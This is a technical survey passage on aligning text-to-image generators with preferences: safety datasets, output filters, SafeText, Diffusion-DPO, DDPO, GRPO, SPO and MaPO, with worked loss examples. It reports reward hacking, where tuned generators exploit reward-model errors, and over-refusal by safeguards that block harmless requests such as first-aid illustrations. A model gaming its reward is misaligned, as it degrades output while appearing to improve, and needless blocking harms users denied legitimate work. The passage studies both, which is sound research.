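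Two automatic detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, produced all the harm rates, so the rates don't measure how many images a person would find harmful. The detectors also flag about 6% of images made from everyday captions. AlignGuard's 7% is close to that background rate, and its true rate could be lower or higher. Liu and colleagues concluded from an experiment on dataset size that more data helps, but the share of images flagged was 10% after tuning on a tenth of the data, 17% after tuning on half, and 7% after tuning on all of it. This uneven pattern suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

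The researchers also claim to remove seven times more harmful concepts than earlier methods, comparing AlignGuard's 723 keywords with the roughly 100 concepts that earlier methods could erase before image quality suffered. UCE, an editing method, did break down when the researchers used it to erase all 723 concepts. Only 2% of its images were flagged, but its CLIP score fell to 3.06, meaning the images no longer had much to do with the captions, so the low share of flagged images may partly reflect a broken generator.

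However, the figure counts keywords in the training data, many of which overlap, and the researchers report results for seven categories rather than for each keyword. In the main comparison, the rival methods received only the seven category names, because two of the three failed on the full list. AlignGuard performed much better than its rivals (the best of them left 22% of images flagged), but it had much more detailed training data.

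### Pick-Safety and its prompts about women

In *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) made a smaller dataset, Pick-Safety, to test MaPO, their tuning method that needs no reference model. They sampled 1,000 examples from Pick-a-Pic whose prompts mentioned women or girls, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each prompt to its core. SDXL then made an ordinary image as the preferred one. For the rejected image, they added a request for sexual content to the prompt. People wrote the original prompts, but again nobody compared the images.

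*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that general reward models sexualise women more than men, which gives some basis for concentrating on women. But the pairs don't cover sexualised men, violence or hate, so "safety" in the dataset's name covers much less than it does in CoProV2. The pairs also treat nudity as wrong in every context, including a life-drawing class. Since "girl" can mean a child, anyone building such a dataset has to remove prompts about minors before generating the rejected images.

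GPT-4o judged the MaPO-tuned model's images safer than a DPO-tuned model's in 87% of comparisons on I2P prompts. This result is only relative, and Hong and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee perfect screening.

In their examples, DPO barely changed SDXL's behaviour. They argue that the original model already tends to produce an ordinary image for an ordinary prompt, so DPO has little to gain from these pairs. AlignGuard's success with DPO fits this explanation, because its pairs include harmful prompts, for which the original model tends to produce the harmful image. AlignGuard also used about 15 times as many pairs.

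### Whose idea of harm?

In CoProV2 and Pick-Safety, whether an image counts as harmful follows from its prompt. Rastogi and colleagues instead measured how much people disagree about harm. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images and their prompts, taken from a public challenge in which participants submitted images they considered unsafe. Of these images, 300 concern sexual content, 250 violence and 450 bias, which includes hate and stereotypes.

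The 637 raters came from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images, and each image received ratings from members of 20 to 30 groups. Raters scored, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The paper gives two response totals, 31,980 and 35,164. The difference may come from raters who failed attention checks. The researchers kept these raters' responses in the dataset but left them out of the main results.

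Agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was low partly because the researchers chose images on which the challenge participants and a panel of trained raters had already disagreed, so the score doesn't mean people disagree this much about harmful images in general.

Group membership explained only a little of the disagreement. Black raters gave an image a higher harm score than white raters with a probability of 57%, and women gave a higher score than men with a probability of 55%, where 50% would mean that neither group tends to score higher. Between the youngest and oldest raters, the figure was 50.3%. All these differences shrank when people estimated how harmful others would find the image. In most groups, members agreed with each other hardly more than with outsiders. The clearest exception was Black raters aged 18 to 27, who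 agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else.

Small differences between groups of raters can still change labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, about as many as real safety evaluations use. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias images that panels of everyone else passed as safe.

A developer who wants one label per image has to decide how to combine such votes. Suppose 25 people rate an image that contains a stereotype, and five of them belong to the group it depicts. If four of these five and four of the other 20 find it harmful, a majority vote would label the image harmless, because only 32% of all raters object, even though 80% of those from the depicted group do. The developer could instead reject any image that most raters from any one group find harmful. That rule protects minorities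 better, but with five raters per group, one or two unusual answers can determine the label.

Using a model to imitate the missing raters doesn't yet solve the problem. Scores from a small version of Gemma, Google's open model, had a correlation of 0.02 with the human ratings, and 0.23 when the prompt described the rater's demographic group. Larger models may do better, but Rastogi and colleagues didn't test any.

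### Filters and changes to the text encoder

Developers can also block harmful images without changing the generator. A prompt filter rejects a request before generation starts, which takes little compute, but it can't catch harmful content that the prompt doesn't mention. An output filter can catch such content because it checks the finished image.

DIVE is a difficult test for output filters. LlavaGuard flagged 34% of its images, ShieldGemma 25%, and the trained raters 24%. All three flagged only 9% of the images, so they often disagreed about which ones were unsafe. All three also missed 307 (68%) of the 450 bias images that DIVE's raters found harmful. LlavaGuard and the trained raters did better on sexual and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on sexual ones. DIVE's images are unusually contentious, so the filters would probably perform better on clear cases.

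A company that runs the generator on its own servers can easily update its filters, but if it publishes the weights, users can switch the filters off. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend building the safety adapter into the published weights, so that removing it requires retraining, and combining tuning with a filter on hosted services. Retraining isn't a high barrier, though, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that making preference tuning less resource-intensive also makes it easier to tune a model towards unsafe images.

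Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, changed the text encoder and left the rest of the generator alone. Their loss is

L = (average change for safe prompts) − λ × (average change for unsafe prompts)

where the change is the distance between a prompt's embedding before and after training, and λ is 0.2. Safe prompts thus keep nearly the same embedding and unsafe ones move away from theirs. For unsafe prompts, the distance depends only on direction and is largest when the new embedding is at a right angle to the old one.

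Training needs only text, so nobody has to make or look at harmful images to build the dataset. Hu and colleagues took 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from a collection by users of Civitai, a prompt-sharing site, selecting them with the collection's numerical safety ratings and an automatic text classifier.

The table compares SafeText with six other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The removal rate is the average reduction in exposed body parts that a detector finds, so a drop from four to one in an image counts as 75%. LPIPS measures how much each method changes the look of images for safe prompts, with 0 meaning no change.

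| Method | What it changes | Removal rate | LPIPS on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe retraining | training images | 71.2% | 0.640 |
| SLD | denoising process | 59.6% | 0.572 |
| ESD | denoising network | 82.6% | 0.502 |
| MACE | denoising network | 88.9% | 0.522 |
| SafeGen | denoising network | 97.0% | 0.581 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 94.4% | 0.512 |
| SafeText | text encoder | **98.7%** | **0.218** |

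SafeText removed slightly more nudity than the next-best methods and changed ordinary images far less. On five other generators, it removed at least 90% of nudity on every test set. But it addresses only nudity and sexual content, and its loss doesn't specify where an unsafe prompt's embedding should go. The user may therefore get an unrelated picture, whereas AlignGuard tends to keep the layout of the original scene.

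These results don't show whether SafeText is better than preference tuning. None of the six methods compared with SafeText uses preference pairs, and Hu and colleagues didn't test AlignGuard. SafeText and AlignGuard both beat versions of ESD, but one study counted exposed body parts and the other counted flagged images in seven categories of harm.

### Blocking harmless images

Any safeguard can block legitimate requests, such as a breastfeeding guide, a war photograph for a history lesson or a poster against domestic violence. *OVERT* (2025) tests for this over-refusal with 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, across nine categories. It also includes 1,785 harmful prompts, because a generator could pass the first test by never refusing anything. Over-refusal was widespread among several leading generators.

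Over-blocking is harder to notice after preference tuning than with a filter. A filter returns an error, while a tuned generator asked for a first-aid illustration may return a pleasant picture without the wound. The usual quality tests are unlikely to catch this. Liu and colleagues, for example, measured image quality on captions of everyday scenes, which are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful.

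SafeText's training data has a similar gap. On the collection's scale from 0 to 32, Hu and colleagues used prompts rated 0 or 1 as safe and those above 8 as unsafe, and left out the rest. This makes the labels more reliable, but the encoder isn't trained on the prompts that are hardest to classify. Developers could add harmless borderline prompts to the training data, with a faithful image as the preferred one and a needlessly censored image as the rejected one. People would have to check these labels, because otherwise a detector that misclassifies a medical drawing as pornography would pass the error on to the generator.

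### Illegal material in Pick-a-Pic

Harmful images can also enter a preference dataset by accident, and can even be the preferred choice. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examined Pick-a-Pic with the Concept2Concept method. The researchers drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples and kept the image the user preferred in each example, or a random one if there was a tie. They then used an object detector to list what each image contained and looked for things that appeared together unexpectedly.

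They found child sexual abuse material, pornography and sexualised pictures of women and girls, and some of men and boys. In the examples they traced back, the prompts hadn't explicitly asked for such content. The samples covered less than 2% of the training examples, so finding the problem didn't require an exhaustive search.

Pick-a-Pic filtered its dataset with a list of forbidden keywords, which misses harmful images generated from harmless prompts. The collection method may have made the problem worse. Users had to judge each pair before seeing another image for the same prompt, so some may have marked the less bad of two unacceptable images as preferred.

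Abdel Magid and colleagues sent the dataset's makers the identifiers of the flagged examples. The makers responded promptly and took the dataset offline. That stopped further downloads from the source but didn't change models already trained on the data, such as PickScore, which was still widely used in 2026.

Checking the images as well as the prompts would reduce the risk, but removing illegal images may not be enough, because a generator can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examines the stricter measure of removing every image of a child from the training data. A child here means anyone under 18, and the measure also covers drawn figures and pictures that show only part of a body. The drawback is that such a generator should also be unable to draw a family picnic or a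 school classroom.

The measure depends on software that can recognise children reliably. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) provides 10,000 lawful, captioned images for testing such software, and people marked 1,675 of them as showing a child. The captions come from a carefully cleaned collection, so software that relies on captions will probably do worse on ordinary web data than on this test.

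## Tuning the generator

Developers can tune a generator with a reward model or directly on preference pairs with DPO. A reward model is better when the goal includes something a program can measure, such as whether a shop sign is spelled correctly, but training with one is slow because the generator must keep making new images. DPO suits a fixed set of carefully checked pairs.

### Backpropagating the reward

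Most reward models are neural networks, so a program can calculate how the score would change if any pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, extends this calculation backwards from the pixels through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Training then moves each weight in the direction that raises the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, write the goal as maximising

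J(θ) = E[r(c, sample(θ, c, x_T))]

where x_T is the starting noise and "sample" stands for the whole denoising process.

The main obstacle is memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that a chain of 50 steps would need about 1 terabyte of GPU memory for a single image, compared with about 20 gigabytes for ordinary training. They halved the 1 terabyte by training a LoRA adapter with about 800,000 weights instead of the generator's 800 million. They also used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when needed. This reduced memory use to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the computation per training step.

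Three methods from 2023 use this approach. ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), by Xu and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The generator denoises an image for at least 30 of 40 steps without recording anything for backpropagation.
2. At a random point in the last ten steps, it jumps straight to an estimate of the finished image.
3. ImageReward scores the estimate, and backpropagation goes through that one step only.
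4. Between these updates, the generator also trains on ordinary captioned images with the usual denoising loss, which slows overfitting to the reward.

DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), by Clark and colleagues, scores the finished image and backpropagates through the last K steps. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, picks K at random between 0 and 50 for each update.

The three groups disagree about how many steps to include. Clark and colleagues got the best reward for the computing used with K = 1, and found that results on aesthetics got worse above K = 10, probably because the gradients became extremely large. Xu and colleagues found that using only the last step made training very unstable. In tests by Prabhudesai and colleagues, the average reward was 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with a random K. But backpropagating through all 50 steps every time made the generator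 produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs (passes through the training prompts). Different training settings may explain much of the disagreement. For example, DRaFT trains only a small adapter, while ReFL updates the generator's own weights.

Training through the last denoising step can improve more than fine detail, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. A change learned at the last step therefore also affects the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues confirmed this by switching their adapter on for only part of the denoising process and finding that its effect depended on the early steps as well as the late ones.

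Backpropagation also worked better than imitating good images. In a test by Xu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 tuned with ReFL won 58.8% of comparisons with the original, while a version fine-tuned on a dataset with the bad images labelled as such won 55.2%. RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes the generator on high-scoring generated images, did much worse with each further round, winning 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

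### Treating denoising as a sequence of actions

Some useful rewards don't allow backpropagation, such as scores from a commercial model that developers can only reach over the internet. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, can still use these rewards because it only needs the score.

DDPO treats each denoising step as an action, as in reinforcement learning for games. At each step, the network calculates an average next image μ_θ, and the sampler adds some random noise with spread s_t. The log-probability of the next image that the sampler actually drew is

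log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2s_t²) + constant

So although the probability of a finished image is very hard to calculate, the probability of each step is easy. DDPO generates an image, scores it and changes the weights in the direction

r(c, x₀) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

In practice, training first subtracts an average score from r. If an image scores above average, the update moves μ_θ at every step towards what the sampler drew, which makes the same choices more likely. For a below-average image, it moves μ_θ away. DDPO also uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

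The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that AlignProp instead treats the whole denoising chain as one action. The gradient then shows how each step contributed to the score. DDPO has only one score per image, so it can't distinguish a step that fixed a hand from one that spoiled the background, and it needs many images to average out the errors.

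Clark and colleagues report that their method learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the LAION aesthetics predictor, where DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran AlignProp and DDPO on the same four GPUs with HPS v2 as the reward. AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

They also asked people to compare images from AlignProp with images from other models, and collected 500 responses per question. The table shows how often people chose AlignProp's images.

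| Compared with | Better image quality | Closer match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (not tuned) | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

These are large gains, but the generator is old and started from a low level. On image quality, AlignProp beat DDPO more often than it beat the original model, so this DDPO run may not have improved it at all. A longer run might have done better.

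Developers can sometimes replace a reward that has no gradient with a differentiable version. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in a form that allows backpropagation. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), another survey, describes training a second network to imitate the reward and backpropagating through that network. The generator may then learn to exploit errors in the imitation, so reinforcement learning is still useful when an exact check is available.

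### GRPO for flow models

A score of 6 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO for language models usually handles this by training a second network to predict the expected score. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for language models in 2024, replaces that network with a comparison within a group. The generator makes several images for the same prompt, and each image gets an advantage:

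A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four images of a mountain lake score 5, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 6, and the squared differences from it are 1, 1, 0 and 4. Their average is 1.5, so the standard deviation is √1.5, or about 1.22.

| Image | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1.63 |

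Training makes the steps that led to image 4 more likely and those that led to images 1 and 2 less likely. Image 3 has no direct effect. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, so the best image in a group gets a positive advantage even if all four are bad. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies differences between nearly equal scores.

To limit the size of each update, GRPO compares the current generator with the version that made the images. If ρ is the probability of a denoising step under the current version divided by its probability under the earlier one, training maximises

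min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A) − β · KL

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. If δ is 0.1, making a step of image 4 more than 10% more likely brings no further gain from that group. The generator then has to make new images before training can push it further in the same direction.

Flow-matching models require one more change. Their usual sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is chosen, so the individual steps have no useful probabilities. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, add noise at each step and adjust the direction of movement to compensate. This makes the steps random enough for reinforcement learning and, in theory, leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. Flow-GRPO also saves time by using fewer denoising steps in training than in normal use. DanceGRPO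 works for both diffusion and flow-matching models, including for video.

### DPO on denoising errors

Applying DPO to a diffusion model involves the same problem as reinforcement learning, because the DPO loss contains the probability of a finished image. Wallace and colleagues solved it in Diffusion-DPO (2023) by replacing that probability with denoising errors. The derivation has four steps:

1. The original loss compares how much more likely the tuned model is than the reference model to produce each image. It is lowest when this ratio is much higher for the preferred image than for the rejected one.
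2. A finished image is the result of many denoising steps, so its log-ratio can be replaced by the sum of the log-ratios for the steps along a path to that image.
3. The log-probability of a step is a constant minus a squared distance, as in DDPO. That distance depends on how well the network predicts the noise, so a lower denoising error means a more likely step.
4. Instead of calculating every step, training picks a random noise level t, adds noise to both images and measures the errors there.

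Write e_θ(x) = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖² for the tuned model's error on image x, and e_ref(x) for the reference model's. The improvement on an image is e_ref(x) − e_θ(x), and the loss is

L = −log σ(B · [improvement on preferred − improvement on rejected])

where B combines β with other constants. The tuned model should therefore beat the reference model on the preferred image by more than it does on the rejected one.

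Suppose the reference model's error is 0.1000 on the preferred image and 0.1200 on the rejected one. Before training, the tuned model is identical to the reference model, so both improvements are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. After some training, the tuned model's errors are 0.0998 and 0.1202. The improvements are 0.0002 and −0.0002, which differ by 0.0004. With B = 2,500, the loss is −log σ(1.0), or about 0.31.

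The loss would also be 0.31 if the errors rose to 0.1002 and 0.1206. The improvements are then −0.0002 and −0.0006, which again differ by 0.0004, although the tuned model has become worse at denoising both images. Baidu encountered this problem when tuning ERNIE-Image. Its generator could lower the loss by making the error on rejected images larger and larger, which damaged the model. Baidu therefore added the errors themselves to the loss:

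L_total = L + 0.35 · e_θ(preferred) + 0.15 · e_θ(rejected)

The last term partly opposes the purpose of DPO, since it rewards the model for denoising the rejected image well, but it prevents the error on that image from growing without limit. ERNIE-Image is a flow-matching model, so its loss uses errors in predicting velocity rather than noise, but otherwise has the same form.

### Why a whole-image preference can mislead

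Diffusion-DPO applies one label to every denoising step. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* with two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People would prefer the first overall because the animals are better arranged, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. The second has cleaner details. Diffusion-DPO treats every step of the first image as better, including the late steps that produced the merged leg. Even a purely aesthetic label would be hard to use here, because the layouts differ so much that the small differences in detail have little influence.

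Their alternative, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), compares images that share a layout:

1. The generator denoises as usual until the noise level falls to 750 on a scale of 1,000, because noisier images are too hard to judge.
2. From then on, it makes four slightly different next versions of the same noisy image at every step.
3. A preference model picks the best and the worst of the four.
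4. The DPO loss for that step uses only these two versions.
5. One of the four, chosen at random, becomes the starting point for the next step.

The two versions in each pair come from the same noisy image, so they differ mainly in detail. To build the preference model, Liang and colleagues further trained PickScore on images with added noise and gave it the noise level as an extra input. They assumed that people's preference between two clean images still holds when the same noise is added to both, so the model learns from whole-image labels and may still confuse layout with detail. SPO reduces the effect of any such confusion by using the model only to compare images with nearly the same layout.

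The full method raised the aesthetics score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.37 to 5.89, but the score fell to 5.11 when the researchers included the noisiest steps. It was 5.34 or lower when the next step always started from the best version or always from the worst, perhaps because training then covered too narrow a range of images. For SDXL, the difference between versions after one step was too small to judge reliably, so the generator runs four steps before each comparison.

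The table shows the results for SDXL. The first four columns are average scores from reward models, and the last is the percentage of correct images on GenEval, which tests prompt following.

| SDXL version | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Aesthetics | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.95 | 26.95 | 0.54 | 5.95 | 53.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 29.31 | 0.94 | 6.02 | **59.6** |
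| MaPO | 22.11 | 28.22 | 0.72 | 6.10 | not tested |
| SPO | **23.06** | **31.80** | **1.08** | **6.36** | 55.2 |

SPO improved aesthetics much more than Diffusion-DPO, but it helped less with prompt following, as expected from a method that concentrates on detail. Its PickScore result is weak evidence because SPO's preference model started from PickScore. In a test with 10 people and 300 prompts, SPO beat Diffusion-DPO on visual appeal in 58.3% of cases and on general preference in only 52.8%, a much smaller gain than the reward scores suggest.

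SPO also needed far less computing than Diffusion-DPO. Training the preference model and tuning SDXL took 234 GPU-hours in total, compared with 4,800 for Diffusion-DPO. Liang and colleagues say that SPO doesn't work with flow-matching models, because their steps aren't random. The noise that Flow-GRPO adds could in principle remove this obstacle.

### Tuning without a reference model

DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, which is a problem when the preferred images look very different from what that model usually makes. Suppose a developer wants cartoons, and the reference model's error is 0.140 on the preferred cartoon and 0.100 on the rejected photograph. Tuning changes these to 0.138 and 0.101. The DPO loss is now low because the error fell on the cartoon and rose on the photograph, but the model still denoises the photograph much better and will probably keep making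 photographs.

MaPO (margin-aware preference optimisation), by Hong and colleagues, drops the reference model. Its loss is

L = e_θ(preferred) − β log σ(T · [φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)]), with φ(x) = e_θ(x) / (exp(e_θ(x)) − 1)

where T is the number of noise levels. The first term is the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image, so the generator learns to imitate that image. The function φ falls as the error rises, so the second term pushes the generator to denoise the preferred image better than the rejected one in absolute terms. If the errors are 0.100 and 0.102 and T is 1,000, then φ is about 0.9508 and 0.9499, and the predicted preference is σ(0.97), or about 72%. In the cartoon example, this term would stay large until the cartoon had the lower error.

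Hong and colleagues tested MaPO on 1,000 pairs of SDXL images in which the preferred image was a cartoon or pixel art and the rejected one was realistic. GPT-4o judged the results and preferred MaPO to both Diffusion-DPO and ordinary fine-tuning in at least 73% of comparisons for cartoons and in nearly all for pixel art. Reducing β, which sets the strength of Diffusion-DPO's penalty for departing from the original model, from 2,500 to as low as 50 didn't solve the problem, so the penalty wasn't simply too strong.

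MaPO is therefore a good choice for teaching a generator a new style from a small dataset. It also suits developers with little GPU memory, because they don't have to load a second model as a reference. On a million pairs from Pick-a-Pic, it took 14.5% less time than Diffusion-DPO and used 17.5% less peak memory, and each GPU could process 16 pairs at once instead of 4. But without a reference model, nothing keeps the generator close to its earlier behaviour, and it learns to imitate the preferred images, including their faults. A developer who only wants small improvements to a strong generator may be better off keeping the reference model.

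For general preferences, the evidence for MaPO is mixed. Hong and colleagues measured about the same HPS v2.1 score for MaPO (31.2) and Diffusion-DPO (31.1), while Liang and colleagues found MaPO clearly behind on HPS v2. Human votes favoured MaPO on Imgsys, a site where anonymous visitors compare images from different generators. In June 2024, the MaPO version of SDXL ranked 7th of 25 there, the original SDXL 18th and the Diffusion-DPO version 20th.

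### Optimising the noise instead of the weights

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and search for better starting noise. ReNO (reward-based noise optimisation), from 2024, does this with generators that turn noise into an image in a single step. It generates an image, scores it with one or more reward models and backpropagates the score to the noise. It then changes the noise slightly and repeats, usually for a few dozen rounds. A penalty keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, because the generator might otherwise produce nonsense.

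An earlier method, DOODL, optimises the noise for generators with many steps. Clark and colleagues point out that this avoids training but makes generation much slower, since the search starts again for every prompt. Using a one-step generator makes each round of the search faster, but one image still takes many times longer than normal. Noise optimisation therefore makes more sense for a poster printed thousands of times than for a service that handles millions of requests. It can also exploit a reward model's faults, although the damage is limited to one image.

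A simpler alternative is to generate many images and keep those with the highest scores. Xu and colleagues did this with sets of 9, 25 or 64 images per prompt, and people preferred ImageReward's selections to random ones 77.1% of the time on average. This method works with any generator and any reward, and it leaves the generator unchanged for other users.

### What developers use and how much they gain

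Diffusion-DPO was the first of these methods to have a major influence on large open generators. In a 2023 human study by Wallace and colleagues, people preferred SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO to the original for both looks and prompt following. Later tests only partly support this. Liang and colleagues reported that the tuned model gained about 6 percentage points on GenEval but less than 0.1 on aesthetics. Hong and colleagues found no change in its aesthetics score (6.03 before and after), and it ranked slightly below the original on Imgsys. Diffusion-DPO probably improved SDXL's prompt following more than the look of its images. Stability AI also used it to tune Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, training LoRA adapters instead of the full set of weights.

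DPO is still common in large generators. Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, both from 2025, use DPO first and a form of GRPO later. This order makes sense because DPO can train on many existing preference pairs with little compute, while GRPO has to generate new images throughout training and so is better saved for the final improvements.

After supervised fine-tuning, Baidu used DPO on human-annotated pairs to improve the aesthetics of ERNIE-Image (2026), an open model with 8 billion parameters. Baidu reports that a strong generator needs only a few DPO steps and that stopping early minimizes reward hacking. The company then trained a faster version, ERNIE-Image-Turbo, which needs only eight network evaluations per image.

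To test the finished models, Baidu showed people anonymous images and asked them to mark each one pass or fail on each of seven criteria. The table gives the pass rates for the two criteria closest to aesthetics and realism.

| Model | Aesthetic design | Physical consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.0 (Google) | 91.4% | 95.2% |
| ERNIE-Image | 83.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 78.0% | 88.4% |
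| ERNIE-Image-Turbo | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 72.0% | 81.6% |

ERNIE-Image did better than the larger Qwen-Image models, but its scores reflect everything from pre-training data to prompt handling, so the table doesn't show how much DPO contributed. Baidu also wrote the test. The faster version lost 7 to 9 percentage points on these criteria, so developers should retest a generator after speeding it up. None of the seven criteria covers harmful content.

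### Practical choices

Developers first have to decide where the pairs come from. Pairs made by the generator itself show its current mistakes, and both images are close to what it can produce. SPO takes this approach furthest, since it needs only 4,000 prompts for tuning and makes new pairs as the generator changes. These pairs still need labels, which SPO gets from its preference model. Images from other generators often come with human labels and can introduce styles that the generator wouldn't produce on its own. They are less useful when the differences between the images have little to do with the generator's faults. A reasonable compromise is to begin with existing human-labelled pairs and then collect a smaller set from the tuned generator.

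The strength of the penalty is harder to copy from earlier work. Wallace and colleagues used a β of 2,500, Liang and colleagues 10 and Baidu 0.05, but these numbers multiply different quantities and can't be compared directly. Developers have to try several values on their own generator and look at the images. With an adapter, they can also reduce the effect of tuning after training by multiplying the adapter's weights by a number between 0 and 1. Clark and colleagues found that this worked better against overfitting than a KL penalty or stopping early. Scaling the weights also lets users choose a milder version of the style.

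More training steps don't necessarily give better images. Clark and colleagues saw their images improve at first and later become nearly identical while the reward stayed high, so the reward can't be used to decide when to stop. A safer method is to save the generator at regular intervals and have people compare the saved versions with the original on prompts not used in training. Strong generators probably need fewer steps, as Baidu found, because they have fewer obvious faults to correct.

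For most developers, an adapter is the better starting point. It needs less memory and is easy to weaken, remove or combine with others. In tests by Prabhudesai and colleagues, an adapter reached a higher reward than tuning all the weights (3.30 versus 3.09), although they also trained on this reward. An adapter's LoRA rank determines the number of added weights, and the right rank depends on the generator. Liang and colleagues used a rank of 4 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 64 for SDXL. Full tuning may still be worthwhile for a large company with plenty of data, especially if the generator has to learn something that a small adapter can't represent.

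## Reward hacking and loss of variety

During tuning, the reward score often keeps rising after the images have stopped improving. The images may get worse (reward hacking) or become nearly the same whatever the starting noise (diversity collapse).

### Why a rising score eventually harms images

A reward score combines real quality with the reward model's errors, and tuning raises whichever is easier to raise. Suppose people like a picture best at a colour saturation of 1, and its real quality at saturation s is −(s − 1)². The reward model overrates strong colour, adding an error of 2s to the score.

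| Saturation | Real quality | Undeserved bonus | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 |

As saturation rises from 0.5 to 1, the score and the quality rise together, so tuning helps at first. Beyond 1, the quality falls, but the bonus grows faster, so the score keeps rising. It peaks at a saturation of 2, where the picture is worse than it was at the start.

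Real reward models make many such errors at once. Apart from oversaturated colours, common results are glossy surfaces, excess detail and the same style whatever the prompt. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a prompt for minimalism that produced an oily, overworked picture. HPS v2.1 gave the picture a high score even though a person had rated it low.

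### Different rewards do different damage

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different rewards on Janus-Pro, an open generator from DeepSeek that builds an image piece by piece instead of denoising it. They tuned one version on HPS v2, one on Grounding DINO (a detector that checks for the requested objects), one on ORM (a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt), and one on HPS v2 and Grounding DINO together. They trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked other scores during training.

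For Janus-Pro-1B, the 1-billion-parameter version, training on HPS v2 raised the HPS and aesthetics scores but lowered the scores for composition and prompt following. That run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the object scores but lowered the scores for preference, aesthetics and technical quality. PickScore didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards.

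The researchers also tested the finished models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades each image. Its consistency grade measures whether the image shows what the prompt means, such as mooncakes for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". The table gives the results for Janus-Pro-1B and the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

| Reward used for tuning | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
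|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS v2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o's three grades for the smaller generator all improved with every reward, despite the reward hacking. GPT-4o even graded the Grounding DINO version as more attractive than the original, although the aesthetics predictor's score had fallen. The larger generator started from a higher level, and HPS v2 clearly reduced its realism. This fits the saturation example, since a weak generator can really improve more before the reward's errors outweigh the gains.

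The images showed each reward's bias. HPS v2 led to vivid backgrounds and unnatural colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with a few easily recognised objects. All versions also produced malformed shapes, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

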